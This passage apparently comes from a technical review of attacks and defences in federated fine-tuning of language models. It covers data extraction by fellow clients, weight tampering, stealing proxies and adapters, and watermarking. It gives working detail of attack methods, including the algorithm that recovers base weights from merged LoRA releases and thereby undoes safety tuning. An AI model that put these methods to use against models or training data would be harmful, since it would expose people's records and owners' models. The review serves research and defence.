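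Some results for large batches also look doubtful. With 1,024 SST texts in a batch, the reported AUC for the LoRA module was 0.958, even though the texts contain about 20,000 words, nearly eight times the limit. For all five modules in that test, the scores at batch sizes 640 and 786 are identical to those at 384 and 512, which suggests a copying error. The results for small batches don't have these problems.

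Deng and colleagues also assume FedSGD, but a FedAvg client's update usually covers far more vectors. The attack is therefore most dangerous to a client with a wide adapter, short texts and small batches.

#### FISGuard

Jiang and Shen (2026), in *FISGuard*, designed a defence that takes away the part of the update that ProjRes relies on. With LoRA, this is the gradient for $A$. FISGuard freezes $A$ and trains only $B$. To choose $A$, the server runs public text through the base model and finds the $r$ strongest directions in the resulting vectors. The client then sends only the gradient for $B$:

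$$\nabla_B F = \sum_i d_i\, (A x_i)^\top$$

Each compressed vector $Ax_i$ has only $r$ entries. If the batch has enough different inputs, the rows of this gradient span all $r$ dimensions. Every candidate's compressed vector then lies in that span and has zero residual, so ProjRes does no better than random guessing.

The proof requires the gradient to have full rank, so $r$ can't exceed the number of independent vectors in the batch. One ordinary sentence can be enough for a rank-8 adapter, but 16 CoLA sentences, which total only about 120 words, would not be enough for an adapter with 384 neurons. The defence therefore suits narrow adapters, which are already hard for ProjRes to attack.

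Jiang and Shen tested the defense on BERT and GPT-2 Large with three datasets, using both bottleneck adapters and LoRA. For bottleneck adapters, they removed the nonlinear function between the two layers, which makes the module mathematically the same as LoRA with a frozen $A$. In most of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and adapter type, the AUC of ProjRes was close to 0.5 and the model's accuracy was close to that of an undefended model.

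Jiang and Shen state that the guarantee applies only to the ProjRes score and is not differential privacy. The finished model can still have a lower loss on its training records than on other records, so the tests in LoRA-Leak may work as before. Jiang and Shen did not try those tests. Clients still have to trust or check the server's choice of $A$.

### What a fellow client can extract

A fellow client can prompt the combined model from every round as often as it likes. In federations of hospitals or courts, it also has documents much like those of the other clients, which makes it easier to write prompts that get the model to output personal details.

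#### Personal details in legal documents

In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated five clients that held Chinese legal documents and shared LoRA adapters for ten rounds. The attacking client searched its own documents for personal details and prompted the model with the 50 tokens before each one. For example, if a prompt ended just before a defendant's date of birth, the model might complete it with another person's date of birth.

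The attacker ran 71,006 such prompts 15 times each to extract 8,870 details that another client had and the attacker did not. It extracted between 19.7% and 30.7% of them, depending on the model, mostly names, addresses and birthdays. With about three million prompts and some extra local training, it extracted 56.57% from Qwen1-8B, but only about one output in 9,000 gave a new detail.

These percentages greatly overstate what the federation leaked. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also ran the prompts on the untuned base models. Baichuan2-7B produced 2,566 of the victim's details before federated tuning and 2,568 after it, and Qwen1-8B produced 2,319 before and 2,483 after. These public documents may have been in the base models' pretraining data. Some matches may also be due to chance, since a million outputs full of common names and dates will include many real ones.

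The paper argues that the 407 details that only the tuned Baichuan2 produced must come from the federated training. But the untuned model produced 405 that the tuned one did not, so random differences between runs could account for both numbers. Masking the labelled details in the training data barely reduced extraction from Qwen1-8B, from 22.93% to 22.74%. Two models with no pretraining on Chinese legal documents still had extraction rates of 23% and 26% after one round of tuning, but there are no scores for those models before tuning.

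A smaller test in the same paper is better evidence of memorisation. The attacker gave the model the beginnings of training texts from all the clients to continue. Federated models came closer to the real continuations than untuned models did, but not as close as models trained on the pooled data. Averaging the clients' adapters therefore seems to reduce memorisation without removing it.

#### Larger models and successive rounds

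*Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the combined model can reproduce emails from the Enron collection. Four clients trained for 60 rounds and used each email only once. The clients uploaded "locally updated model parameters", which could mean adapters or full weights. The attack works the same way in either case because it needs only the combined model's predictions.

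In one test, the attacker gave the model no prompt at all and let it write 30 texts per round. About 10% of the texts had a similarity of over 90% to some training email. In the other, the attacker had the first 80% of an email and asked for the rest. The table shows how often the model completed it almost perfectly, with a ROUGE-L score above 0.95:

| Model size | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 | Rounds 31–40 |
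| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 3B | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 8B | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 13B | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Larger models leaked more up to eight billion parameters, but leakage was almost the same at 13 billion. Ran and colleagues instead found that, for LoRA adapters with about the same number of trained parameters, the risk of membership inference rose with the size of the base model up to roughly one billion parameters and then declined.

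Completing one email in a hundred is a low success rate for an attacker who already has most of the text, and the last fifth of an email may be little more than a standard signature. But if the rate held in a federation with a million records, the model could complete about 10,000 of them.

Guo and colleagues also made the attack stronger by comparing two consecutive rounds. When a client trains on a text, the next combined model gives the words in it a higher probability, even if they are still not the most likely ones. Let $\pi_T$ be the model's predictions for the next token after round $T$, and let $\tilde\pi_T$ be the same predictions with the least likely tokens removed. The attacker reweights them by how much each token has gained:

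$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\pi_T - \pi_{T-1}}{\theta}\right) \odot \tilde\pi_T$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two numbers for each token, and $\theta$ controls how strongly the gains count. The previous round plays the same role as the base model in LoRA-Leak. This method increased leakage by about 10% on average in the tests without a prompt, and by 21.4% in one test with partial emails on the 8B model.

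#### Tampering by a participant

A client trying to extract other clients' records can also benefit from keeping old copies of the model. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2026) found that models from intermediate rounds leaked more than the final one. In many federations, only some of the clients take part in each round, so the model partly forgets one client's records while it trains on the others'.

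This seems to conflict with the results of Guo and colleagues, who found that leakage rose for most of the training. But they tested each model on records from the preceding round, when later training had not yet weakened the memorization. Together, the two results suggest that a client's records are most exposed just after it takes part, and that an attacker who saves every round's model can still extract records that are no longer recoverable from the final one.

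Rashid and colleagues then strengthened the model's memorization. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on phone numbers, passwords and similar text, the weights in the feed-forward parts of the last few layers changed most. The attacker pushes these weights further in the direction that such training would move them. One method increases the difference between these weights and a reference model's, and another trains a separate model to predict how the weights change.

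An attacker who tampered with the weights only in a private copy, after training, recovered up to 63% of the sensitive text. One who also uploaded tampered weights during training recovered up to 71%, with no help from the server. The methods also raised the recall of membership inference, the share of training records it finds, by 29%. A recovery counted as successful if the model reproduced the secret exactly after being given the words that preceded it, so the attacker still needs to know or guess those words.

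In this attack, clients share model weights through FedAvg, and the attacker alters weights in the base model's layers. If clients exchanged only adapters, everyone else's base model would stay frozen, so the attacker could only upload a tampered adapter. LoRA modules in the last feed-forward layers might allow a similar attack, and LoRA-Leak also found the most leakage in the feed-forward "up" and "gate" matrices. The 71% recovery rate therefore shows that sharing weights is risky, but it can't be assumed to hold for small adapters.

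### When a trained model counts as anonymous

European data protection law applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so a hospital has good reason to want its adapter to count as anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that an AI model trained on personal data is not always anonymous.

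A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through prompts, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities decide case by case, and the Board expects developers to document their safeguards and their tests against known attacks, including membership inference and reconstruction.

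A hospital therefore can't rely on sharing only an adapter to protect its training records. It should test the adapter together with its base model, since a recipient will have both, and include attacks that compare the two. If other clients receive the model in every round, the hospital should also test the earlier versions, which may leak more than the final one. The Board did not set a maximum AUC, so a hospital can't determine from a score of 0.6 alone whether the model is anonymous.

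In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data, which have been stripped of direct identifiers such as names, are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. It depends on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The case was about comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, but if the same reasoning applies to adapters, a client's update could be personal data for a server that can test it against known letters, while the final adapter might be anonymous for an outsider who can't.

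## Can a client steal the owner's model from its compressed copy?

A model owner who sends out a proxy can lose the model in three ways. The client may find the proxy good enough and keep it, or it may use the proxy's weights to rebuild the full model. If the owner later hands out tuned versions of the full model, recipients may also be able to recover the base model from them. Most published experiments measure only how well the proxy performs.

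### Keeping the proxy

*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) adopts the three conditions that Xiao and colleagues set for offsite-tuning. The plugged-in model must beat the untuned model, beat the tuned proxy, and perform nearly as well as a directly tuned one. Only the comparison with the tuned proxy concerns theft, and even a tiny lead satisfies it.

ScaleOT builds its proxy by first ranking the layers by importance. It repeatedly swaps half of them for small trainable networks called "harmonizers", measures the loss on public text, and raises the importance scores of the layers that were present when the loss was below average. In the finished proxy, harmonizers replace the least important quarter of the layers. In the other frozen layers, the owner replaces each attention matrix with a low-rank approximation that keeps only the strongest directions.

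The low-rank step does the most to keep the client's tuned proxy weaker than the plugged-in model. On GPT2-XL, averaged over eight question-answering tests, the plugged-in model led the proxy by 1.6 points without this step and by 4.3 points with it. The step lowered the plugged-in model's score by only 0.8 points.

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, build a proxy without any training. They treat compression as a change $\delta$ to a weight matrix and score each candidate change:

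$$\text{score}(\delta) = \left\| H\delta \right\|_1 - \lambda \left\langle g, \delta \right\rangle$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss for that matrix, $H$ is an approximation of its second derivatives, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term estimates how much the compression distorts the gradients, and the second estimates how much it raises the loss. The owner chooses changes with low scores to get a proxy that is good to train against but performs badly.

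The table shows average accuracy over the same eight tests:

| Model and method | Full model, untuned | Tuned proxy | Full model after plug-in | Full model, tuned directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL, ScaleOT | 41.9 | 45.0 | 49.3 | 49.9 |
| OPT-1.3B, ScaleOT | 42.5 | 46.2 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| OPT-1.3B, GradOT | 42.5 | 45.0 | 49.8 | 49.9 |
| OPT-6.7B, ScaleOT | 48.4 | 50.3 | 55.5 | not tested |
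| OPT-6.7B, GradOT | 48.4 | 50.2 | 55.4 | not tested |
| LLaMA-7B, ScaleOT | 49.8 | 49.8 | 58.2 | not tested |
| LLaMA-7B, GradOT | 49.8 | 52.1 | 58.2 | not tested |

(For ScaleOT's OPT-6.7B proxy, the paper prints an average of 49.5, but its eight scores average 50.3.)

Both methods meet all three conditions on the smaller models. On the larger models, they meet the two conditions the experiments tested, and the owner's lead over the client grows to between five and eight points. A hospital might still accept that loss to avoid sending patient records to the owner.

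The tuned proxies also match or beat the untuned full model, but this overstates the threat to the owner, because nearly all of the difference on the larger models comes from WebQuestions, where the untuned LLaMA-7B scores zero. Without that test, GradOT's tuned proxy averages 55.3 on LLaMA-7B, below the untuned full model's 56.9.

A proxy's low accuracy before tuning gives little protection if the client can raise it by tuning. Yao and colleagues cite the low accuracy of GradOT's untuned proxy as a sign of better protection. On OPT-1.3B it averaged 27.3, the lowest of the five methods they compared. But a client would tune the proxy before using it, and tuning raised the average to 45.0, higher than for the two other methods that build a proxy without training.

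These tests also assume that the client trains only the few layers the owner has marked as trainable. A client that wanted to keep the proxy could train every layer on its own records and on public text, so the measured leads are probably too high. Fan and colleagues designed FedProxy to give clients a powerful proxy, which makes keeping it more tempting.

The size of the owner's lead in FedPFT is unknown because Peng and colleagues report the full model's accuracy after plug-in but not the tuned proxy's. They also did not test an attack on the proxy.

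### How much of the full model the proxy contains

A client that wants to rebuild the full model starts with any original weights the proxy still has. For FedPFT, we can count these from the design, which thins only the feed-forward parts of BERT-base's ten middle layers. At the model's width of 768, each of its 12 layers has $4 \times 768^2$ attention weights and $8 \times 768^2$ feed-forward weights before thinning.

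| Part of BERT-base | Weights | What the client receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention in all 12 layers | 28.3 million | Apparently the originals |
| Feed-forward parts of the first and last layers | 9.4 million | Apparently the originals |
| Remaining neurons in the other ten layers | 11.8 million | Versions altered by distillation |
| Removed neurons in those ten layers | 35.4 million | Nothing |

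The originals make up 37.7 million of the 84.9 million weights, or 44%. Peng and colleagues give the sizes of the full model and the proxy as 81M and 47M, which match this count if M means $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. The full model then has exactly 81M weights and the proxy 47.25M.

The client apparently receives exact copies of the attention matrices, because the paper defines the proxy as an untouched set of parameters joined to a compressed set, and the attention matrices belong to the untouched set. However, the paper does not specify which weights the first distillation may change. If distillation adjusts the attention matrices, the client receives close copies instead.

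FedPFT compresses only the Transformer layers, so the client also gets the uncompressed embedding layer, which it needs to run the proxy. In BERT-base, the embedding layer has about 23.8 million weights, and including them raises the client's share to 57%.

BERT is free to download, so these numbers matter only as a guide to private models. For any model with the same proportions and $L$ layers, the share of original Transformer weights is

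$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{4}{3L}$$

The share of the model's weights exposed falls as the model gets deeper, but never below a third. For a model with GPT-3's 96 layers, it would be about 35%, or some 60 billion weights.

The altered neurons also contain information about the removed ones. During distillation, the owner pulls the product of the proxy's two feed-forward matrices, $W_1'W_2'$, towards the original product $W_1W_2$. Each thinned layer has 768 neurons, just enough for the two products to match exactly. If distillation succeeds, the client could therefore compute $W_1'W_2'$ and get a close approximation of $W_1W_2$. This would narrow down the original matrices but not determine them, because feed-forward parts with the same product can still behave differently.

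Other proxies contain even more of the original model. ScaleOT never trains the layers it keeps and compresses only their attention matrices. For GPT2-XL, the client receives four whole layers and the original feed-forward parts of 32 more, about 53% of the Transformer weights. GradOT does no training, so every feed-forward neuron it keeps has its original weights. With the settings for OPT-6.7B, that comes to about 59%.

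Distilling the whole proxy hides more of the owner's exact weights. When Xiao and colleagues distilled the middle of GPT2-XL, only the four outer layers of 48 stayed unchanged. They did not distil BLOOM-7.1B, and the client received 16 of its 30 layers unchanged. But distillation also brings the proxy's performance closer to the full model's, so thorough distillation gives the client a more useful model, even though it contains fewer of the original weights.

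#### Whether anyone has rebuilt a model this way

Apparently no one has published an attack that reconstructs a full model from an offsite-tuning or FedPFT proxy. Xiao and colleagues left the question to future research in 2023, and ScaleOT and GradOT measure protection only by the gap in accuracy. Because so few people seem to have tried, the lack of an attack is weak evidence of safety.

The obvious way to attack FedPFT would be to replace the removed neurons with new ones and train them on public text, leaving the original weights in place. This should take far less compute than training from scratch, because the attention matrices and embeddings already work. It is unknown how close the result would come to the owner's model. The owner realigns the proxy with the full model every ten rounds, so an attacker might also save every version, or about 50 over 500 rounds.

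Access to the finished model would make the attack easier, because the client could train replacements for the missing parts to reproduce the model's answers. *MirageNet* (2026), a paper on protecting models on users' own devices, describes a similar attack on models with only some of their weights disguised. The attacker finds the disguised weights, keeps the rest, and uses queries to train replacements. *MirageNet* reports that this recovers a high-fidelity copy when most of the weights are unprotected. A proxy omits weights instead of disguising them, but the attacker's task is much the same.

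A good test would use a proxy of an open model with several billion parameters and treat the original as secret. Researchers would give the attacker a fixed budget, say 1% of the computation used to train the original, and compare the rebuilt model with one trained from random weights on the same budget. They would run the test with and without queries to the full model. If the proxy saved the attacker most of the computation, a gap of a few points between proxy and plug-in performance would give the owner little protection.

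### Disguised weights and trusted hardware

An owner can also avoid sending out a readable copy. *ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) sends the full model to a cloud provider but disguises most of its weights. The remaining weights stay in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a sealed part of the hardware that the provider cannot look into. The client sends encrypted records to the TEE, so the design is meant to protect both the model and the data.

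Inside the TEE, software multiplies the token vectors $X$ by a random matrix $R$ and the weights $W$ by its inverse. The two cancel out when the provider's ordinary processors multiply the results:

$$(X^\top R)(R^{-1} W) = X^\top W$$

For example, the dot product of a token vector $(2, 1)$ and a column of weights $(1, 3)$ is $2 + 3 = 5$. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives $(-1, 2)$ and $(-3, 1)$, whose dot product is also $3 + 2 = 5$. The provider can therefore do the arithmetic without seeing the original numbers. Steps such as normalisation don't work on the rotated vectors, so the vectors go back into the TEE for those steps.

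In GPT2-XL, the TEE needs only 5.2% of the parameters. Frikha and colleagues tuned the model with LoRA and lost almost no accuracy. On WebQuestions, it scored 32.6% with the disguise, 32.4% without it, and 19.9% with offsite-tuning. The random matrices have to be orthogonal, meaning they only rotate or reflect vectors, because with arbitrary random matrices, rounding errors built up until the score was zero.

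The method slows tuning, which took 1.5 times as long for the smallest GPT-2 and 4.3 times as long for GPT2-XL. This is much less than the slowdown from computing on encrypted numbers, which by the estimates in the paper is a factor of 100 to 100,000 even for much smaller models. The experiments used a second graphics card in place of a real TEE, so actual delays could differ.

#### How safe the disguise is

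Frikha and colleagues argue that the method is secure but did not test it with attacks. They argue mainly that the provider has too few equations to work out the inputs and weights. The provider sees the products of the two, and for any invertible matrix $M$, another set of inputs and weights would give the same products, so it can't tell which set is real.

This argument leaves out what else the provider sees. It has the disguised weights $W^* = R^{-1}W$ themselves, and because $R$ is orthogonal,

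$$W^{*\top} W^* = W^\top W$$

The disguise hides the directions of the columns but not their lengths or the angles between them. The same is true of the token vectors, so the provider can see how similar any two tokens are. Frikha and colleagues suggest drawing new random matrices every hour to prevent statistical attacks, but every rotation preserves lengths and angles.

The disguise is weakest when the owner built its model from a public one. *MirageNet* describes how attackers can match disguised weights to similar public weights and then undo the disguise with simple linear transformations. It does not test ObfuscaTune, but the idea carries over easily. If $W_0$ is the public matrix, the provider looks for the rotation that brings $W^*$ closest to it:

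$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \left\| R\,W^* - W_0 \right\|^2$$

This standard problem can be solved exactly with one matrix decomposition. If tuning changed the public weights only slightly, the solution should be close to the real $R$, and the provider could then undo the disguise on the private weights and on the client's token vectors. This attack would not work on a model that the owner trained from scratch, because there is no related public model to compare it with.

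The method also depends on the client and the cloud provider being separate parties. Only the client can log in to query the model, and only the provider has the disguised weights. A hospital that ran the hardware itself would have both the login and the weights. It could choose the input texts and observe the TEE's output, which the security argument assumes nobody can do.

### Working back from tuned models to the base model

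An owner may release tuned versions of the full model while keeping the base model secret. The base may be more valuable because it suits many tasks, or more dangerous because it lacks the safety training of the released versions. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that an attacker can recover the base weights almost exactly from several LoRA-tuned versions. The attacker needs only the merged weights, not the LoRA matrices.

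Their method, *Spectral DeTuning*, works on one weight matrix at a time. Each of the $n$ released models has a matrix $W_i' = W + M_i$, where $W$ is the shared base and $M_i$ is a LoRA change of rank at most $r$. The attacker looks for the base and the changes that fit best:

$$\min_{W,\, M_1, \dots, M_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| W_i' - (W + M_i) \right\|^2 \quad \text{with rank } M_i \le r$$

Solving for everything at once is hard, but each half is easy when the other is fixed. The algorithm therefore alternates:

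1. Start with the average of the released matrices as the estimate of $W$.
2. Subtract the estimate from each released matrix, and keep only the $r$ strongest directions of the difference. These are the estimates of $M_i$.
3. Subtract each $M_i$ from its released matrix, and average the results to get a better estimate of $W$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three models share a 3 by 3 base matrix, and each has added 3 to a different entry on the diagonal. The average of the three models is higher than the base by 1 at each diagonal entry. Subtracting this average from the first model leaves 2, −1 and −1 on the diagonal. The strongest direction is the one with the 2, so the attacker takes that as the first model's change, and does the same for the other two models. Step 3 then gives an estimate of the base that is too high by 1/3 at each diagonal entry,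 and the next round reduces the error to 1/9.

The method needs at least three models. With only two, if each has added 3 to a different entry, the average is 1.5 too high at both entries, and each model differs from the average by 1.5 at one entry and −1.5 at the other. These differences are the same size, so the attacker can't tell which model changed which entry.

In practice, Horwitz and colleagues used more than three:

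| Base model | Merged LoRA models used | Mean $\log_{10}$ error, simple average | Mean $\log_{10}$ error, Spectral DeTuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT (images) | 5 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion (image generation) | 5 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned to follow instructions | 12 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, then tuned on human preferences | 8 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The error is the mean squared difference from the true weights. For Stable Diffusion, it fell by about ten orders of magnitude. In the last row, the recovered "base" is the model just before preference tuning. The recovered models also produced nearly the same images as the originals, and very similar text. The Stable Diffusion models came from a public website where users share their own versions, so the attack does not depend on laboratory conditions.

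The attacker also needs no training data and never runs the model, and a cluster of desktop graphics cards can process Mistral-7B in under five minutes. The attacker doesn't have to know the ranks either, because the difference between two released matrices has a rank of at most $r_i + r_j$, and comparing all the pairs gives the individual ranks. This worked in every combination that Horwitz and colleagues tried, and they knew of no defence against the attack.

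#### When a federation would release such models

Most federations don't give an attacker this opportunity. When clients exchange ordinary adapters, they already have the base model. When they train on a compressed proxy, the owner normally keeps the full model, with the trained adapters plugged in, and lets clients query it.

The risk arises when the owner gives clients the full tuned model to run themselves. Hospitals have good reason to ask for this, since it keeps their inputs private. Suppose the owner tunes a separate version for each of eight hospitals and delivers it as merged weights. Each hospital has only its own version, but hospitals that pooled all eight, or an intruder who collected them, would have as many as it took to reverse the preference tuning of Mistral-7B.

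Versions from successive rounds of one federation would be less useful, because each contains much of the change from the round before. The algorithm can't separate the base from a change that all the versions share, so it would produce a partly tuned model.

A client that took part in the training may be able to recover the base weights without Spectral DeTuning. FedPFT's clients, for example, already have the combined LoRA modules for the attention matrices. If the owner released the merged full model, a client with the final modules could subtract $BA$ from each attention matrix and have the base weights after a single release. The feed-forward weights would need no correction, because FedPFT's clients never change them. An owner who wants to keep the base model secret should therefore treat even one merged release to the clients as a release of the base model.

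## Copying an adapter and proving who owns it

Clients that exchange ordinary adapters already have the base model, and each of them receives the combined adapter. To steal that adapter, a client only has to keep the file, which is usually small. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a client can also leak the model during training, because it receives a working version every round.

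The client normally has a right to use the adapter, so theft means breaking the terms, for instance by selling the file or using it after leaving the federation. The client can also add $BA$ to the base model's weights, train the result further, and sell it. The buyer then gets what looks like an ordinary model, with no separate adapter to compare with the original.

### Free-riding

A client can get the adapter without training anything. Li, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *FedIPR*, describe two kinds of these *free-riders*. One builds a fake update from the models of the previous two rounds. The other returns the latest model with a little random noise added so that it looks trained.

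The other clients may hardly notice a free-rider. Suppose three clients have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the average, and the third returns the adapter unchanged. The adapter then moves nine tenths as far as it would have if only the first two had taken part. A free-rider that claims to have few examples gets a small weight, so it does little damage and is hard to spot. Secure aggregation makes it even harder to spot, because the server sees only the sum of the updates.

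### Moving an adapter to another base model

A LoRA adapter is a set of corrections to particular weight matrices. Another model's matrices may have different sizes, and even when the sizes match, the same position can have a different function. These differences are an obstacle for a thief who wants to move the adapter to a newer model or hide where it came from, but not for a client that has the right base model.

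Adapters are easiest to transfer between related models. *LoRA-X* (2025) and *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) move adapters between versions of an image generator without training data. Both rely on the strong correlation between the versions' layers. LoRA-X needs specially built adapters, while the later method works with standard ones. The plug-in step in FedProxy is also a transfer between related models, from a compressed model to the full one.

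Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, tried to move adapters between unrelated language models. For each pair of corresponding weight matrices, $W_s$ in the source model and $W_t$ in the target, the method has three steps:

1. Find the strongest directions of both matrices, $W_s \approx U_s \Sigma_s V_s^\top$ and $W_t \approx U_t \Sigma_t V_t^\top$. The experiments kept 320 directions.
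2. Find the linear map $P$ that brings the source directions closest to the target ones, by minimising $\|PU_s - U_t\|^2$, and do the same for $V_s$ and $V_t$. Call the mapped directions $\tilde U$ and $\tilde V$.
3. Project the adapter's change $\Delta W_s$ onto them:

$$\Delta W_t = \tilde U\,(\tilde U^\top \Delta W_s \tilde V)\,\tilde V^\top$$

In the second step, the columns of $U_s$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so $P = U_t U_s^\top$ gives a perfect fit and $\tilde U$ is just $U_t$. The formula therefore keeps only the part of the old change that lies in the new model's strongest directions. It does not establish that those directions mean the same thing in both models. The formula as written also requires the two matrices to have the same size, but the tested models differ in width.

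Xia and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They report an average relative gain over the base model of 0.85% for transferred adapters and 0.98% for adapters trained directly on the target, but the individual results in their table average 0.67% and 1.32%. By either pair of averages, direct training improved the models so little that there was not much to transfer. The most informative result is for LLaMA-3.2-3B on HellaSwag, where direct training raised accuracy from 56.6% to 60.9% but the transferred adapter reached only 56.7%.

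Retraining looks more promising for a thief. In *Trans-LoRA*, Wang (2024) uses a language model to generate synthetic examples that resemble a small sample of the original task's data, then trains a new adapter on them for the new base model. Wang reports that the new adapters did at least as well as the old ones, even across model families. Retraining takes about as long as training the first adapter did, according to Xia and colleagues. A fellow client is well placed to do this, because its own records can serve as the sample. The adapter file alone is not enough, because the method has to run the old adapter on its original base model.

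### StolenLoRA: copying through queries

An outsider without the adapter file may still be able to query the adapted model, for example through a paid service. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the general attack, in which the attacker sends a limited number of inputs, records the answers and trains a substitute model on them. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) applies this attack to LoRA. The substitute is a public model with a new adapter, so the attacker has to reproduce only what the fine-tuning added.

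The models under attack were image classifiers with rank-4 adapters. The attacker knew the names of the classes but had none of the training images. The attack goes as follows:

1. A language model writes varied descriptions of each class, covering such things as background, pose and lighting, and an image generator turns each one into a picture. The class name serves as a provisional label.
2. The attacker trains a first substitute on ten pictures per class, without any queries.
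3. The attacker generates more pictures and has the substitute classify them. When the substitute agrees with the provisional label and is at least 95% confident, the attacker keeps that label and saves a query.
4. Among the remaining pictures, the attacker sends those with the lowest confidence to the victim model, retrains the substitute on the answers, and repeats the process until the budget of 10,000 queries runs out.

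A simpler version queries the victim about every generated picture. The table shows test accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Victim | Same base, all pictures | Same base, uncertain pictures | Different base, all pictures | Different base, uncertain pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds (CUBS200) | 88.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Objects (Caltech256) | 94.5 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 51.8 | 65.0 |
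| Rooms (Indoor67) | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 59.2 | 65.1 |
| Food (Food101) | 91.1 | 79.0 | 80.6 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| Flowers (Flowers102) | 98.7 | 93.7 | 87.5 | 59.3 | 61.2 |

The abstract reports a success rate of up to 96.60%, "even in cross-backbone scenarios", meaning with a different base model. But that figure comes from a test with the same base model, and it is the substitute's accuracy on Indoor67 divided by the victim's. With a different base, the best version of the attack reached 49% to 76% of the victim's accuracy. Some of this drop may be due to the other base being weaker, since its pretraining used fewer images.

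Only part of the substitute's accuracy is stolen. A good public model trained on generated pictures labelled with their class names would probably recognise many birds and flowers without querying the model being copied.

As a defence, Wang and colleagues train two adapters that are both accurate but differ as much as possible in their output probabilities. For each query, the service picks one at random. On the bird dataset with the same base, this cut the accuracy of an older attack, KnockoffNets, from 70.9% to 20.8%. The defence was weakest against StolenLoRA, the attack it was meant to stop, which lost only 9.6 points in the version that chooses uncertain pictures. An attacker might weaken the defence further by sending each picture several times to see both adapters' answers.

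All of this concerns image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes, so it is poor evidence of how many queries it would take to copy an adapter that writes discharge letters.

### FedIPR: a private mark from every client

Since nothing stops a client from copying a file, researchers have tried to make copies recognisable. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that the owner can later find in a suspicious model. FATE-LLM includes FedIPR, in which each client adds its own mark to the shared model:

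1. The client makes up a secret string of $N$ bits and a secret matrix $E$. It also prepares *triggers*, slightly altered inputs with deliberately wrong labels.
2. During local training, the client adds two terms to its loss. One teaches the model to give the chosen labels to the triggers. The other adjusts a chosen set of shared parameters $w$ until the signs of the numbers in $wE$ spell out the secret string.
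3. The server averages the clients' models as usual.
4. If a suspicious model turns up, the client computes $wE$ from its parameters and counts the matching bits. If the client can only query the model, it tries the triggers instead.

Suppose $w$ is $(0.5, -0.2)$ and one column of $E$ is $(1, 1)$. Their dot product is 0.3, which is positive and so represents a 1. If the client's string has a 0 in that position, the extra loss term pushes the sum of the two parameters below zero.

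Another client may need the same sum to be positive. With enough parameters such conflicts are avoidable, and Li and colleagues prove how many are enough. If $K$ clients each embed $N$ bits in $M$ parameters, and their secret matrices are suitably independent, then some setting of the parameters satisfies every bit as long as $KN \le M$. With more bits than that, some setting still gets at least this share right:

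$$\frac{KN + M}{2KN}$$

This is the result when $M$ of the bits are right and half of the rest are too. Ten clients with 100 bits each in 600 parameters can therefore match at least 80% of their bits. That is still strong evidence, because a random string would match 80 of 100 bits less than once in a billion tries. In experiments with up to 20 clients, the match was close to 100% below the limit and fell to about 80% above it. The marks lowered the model's accuracy by no more than two points.

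The marks also survived attempts to remove them. After 50 more epochs of training without the watermark terms, all the bits were still readable and the model still gave the chosen label to over 90% of the triggers. But Li and colleagues used small models and put the bits in the scale parameters of normalisation layers, which stay frozen when clients train only LoRA modules. Further training erased many of the bits when they put them in ordinary convolution weights instead.

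LoRA has enough parameters to hold the bits. Ten thousand clients with 40 bits each need 400,000 parameters, slightly more than there are in six rank-8 modules for 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. But different pairs of matrices can make the same adapter, so a thief can change every entry of $B$ and $A$ without changing what the adapter does. Signs read from $A$ or $B$ would then match the bits no better than chance, so clients would have to embed the bits in the product $BA$.

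Li and colleagues also use the marks to expose free-riders. In a test with 20 honest clients and two free-riders, the honest clients' bits matched almost completely within 30 rounds, while only about half of the free-riders' bits matched, as expected from guessing. This works only against careless free-riders. The loss term for the bits doesn't involve any training data, so a free-rider could train on that term alone and pass the check without contributing any records.

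### When the server is the thief

The server can also misuse a model, for example by deploying it for a purpose the clients never agreed to. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026), in *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, study clients that train on watermarked text. A secret key slightly shifts the word choices of the model that generates this text. A model trained on enough of the text picks up the same bias, which the client can detect by querying the trained model.

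Several such watermarks survived plain averaging. But a server can also filter out unusual updates, with the stated purpose of blocking sabotage. None of the existing text watermarks that Huang and colleagues tested remained reliably detectable after the strongest filter, RandEigen.

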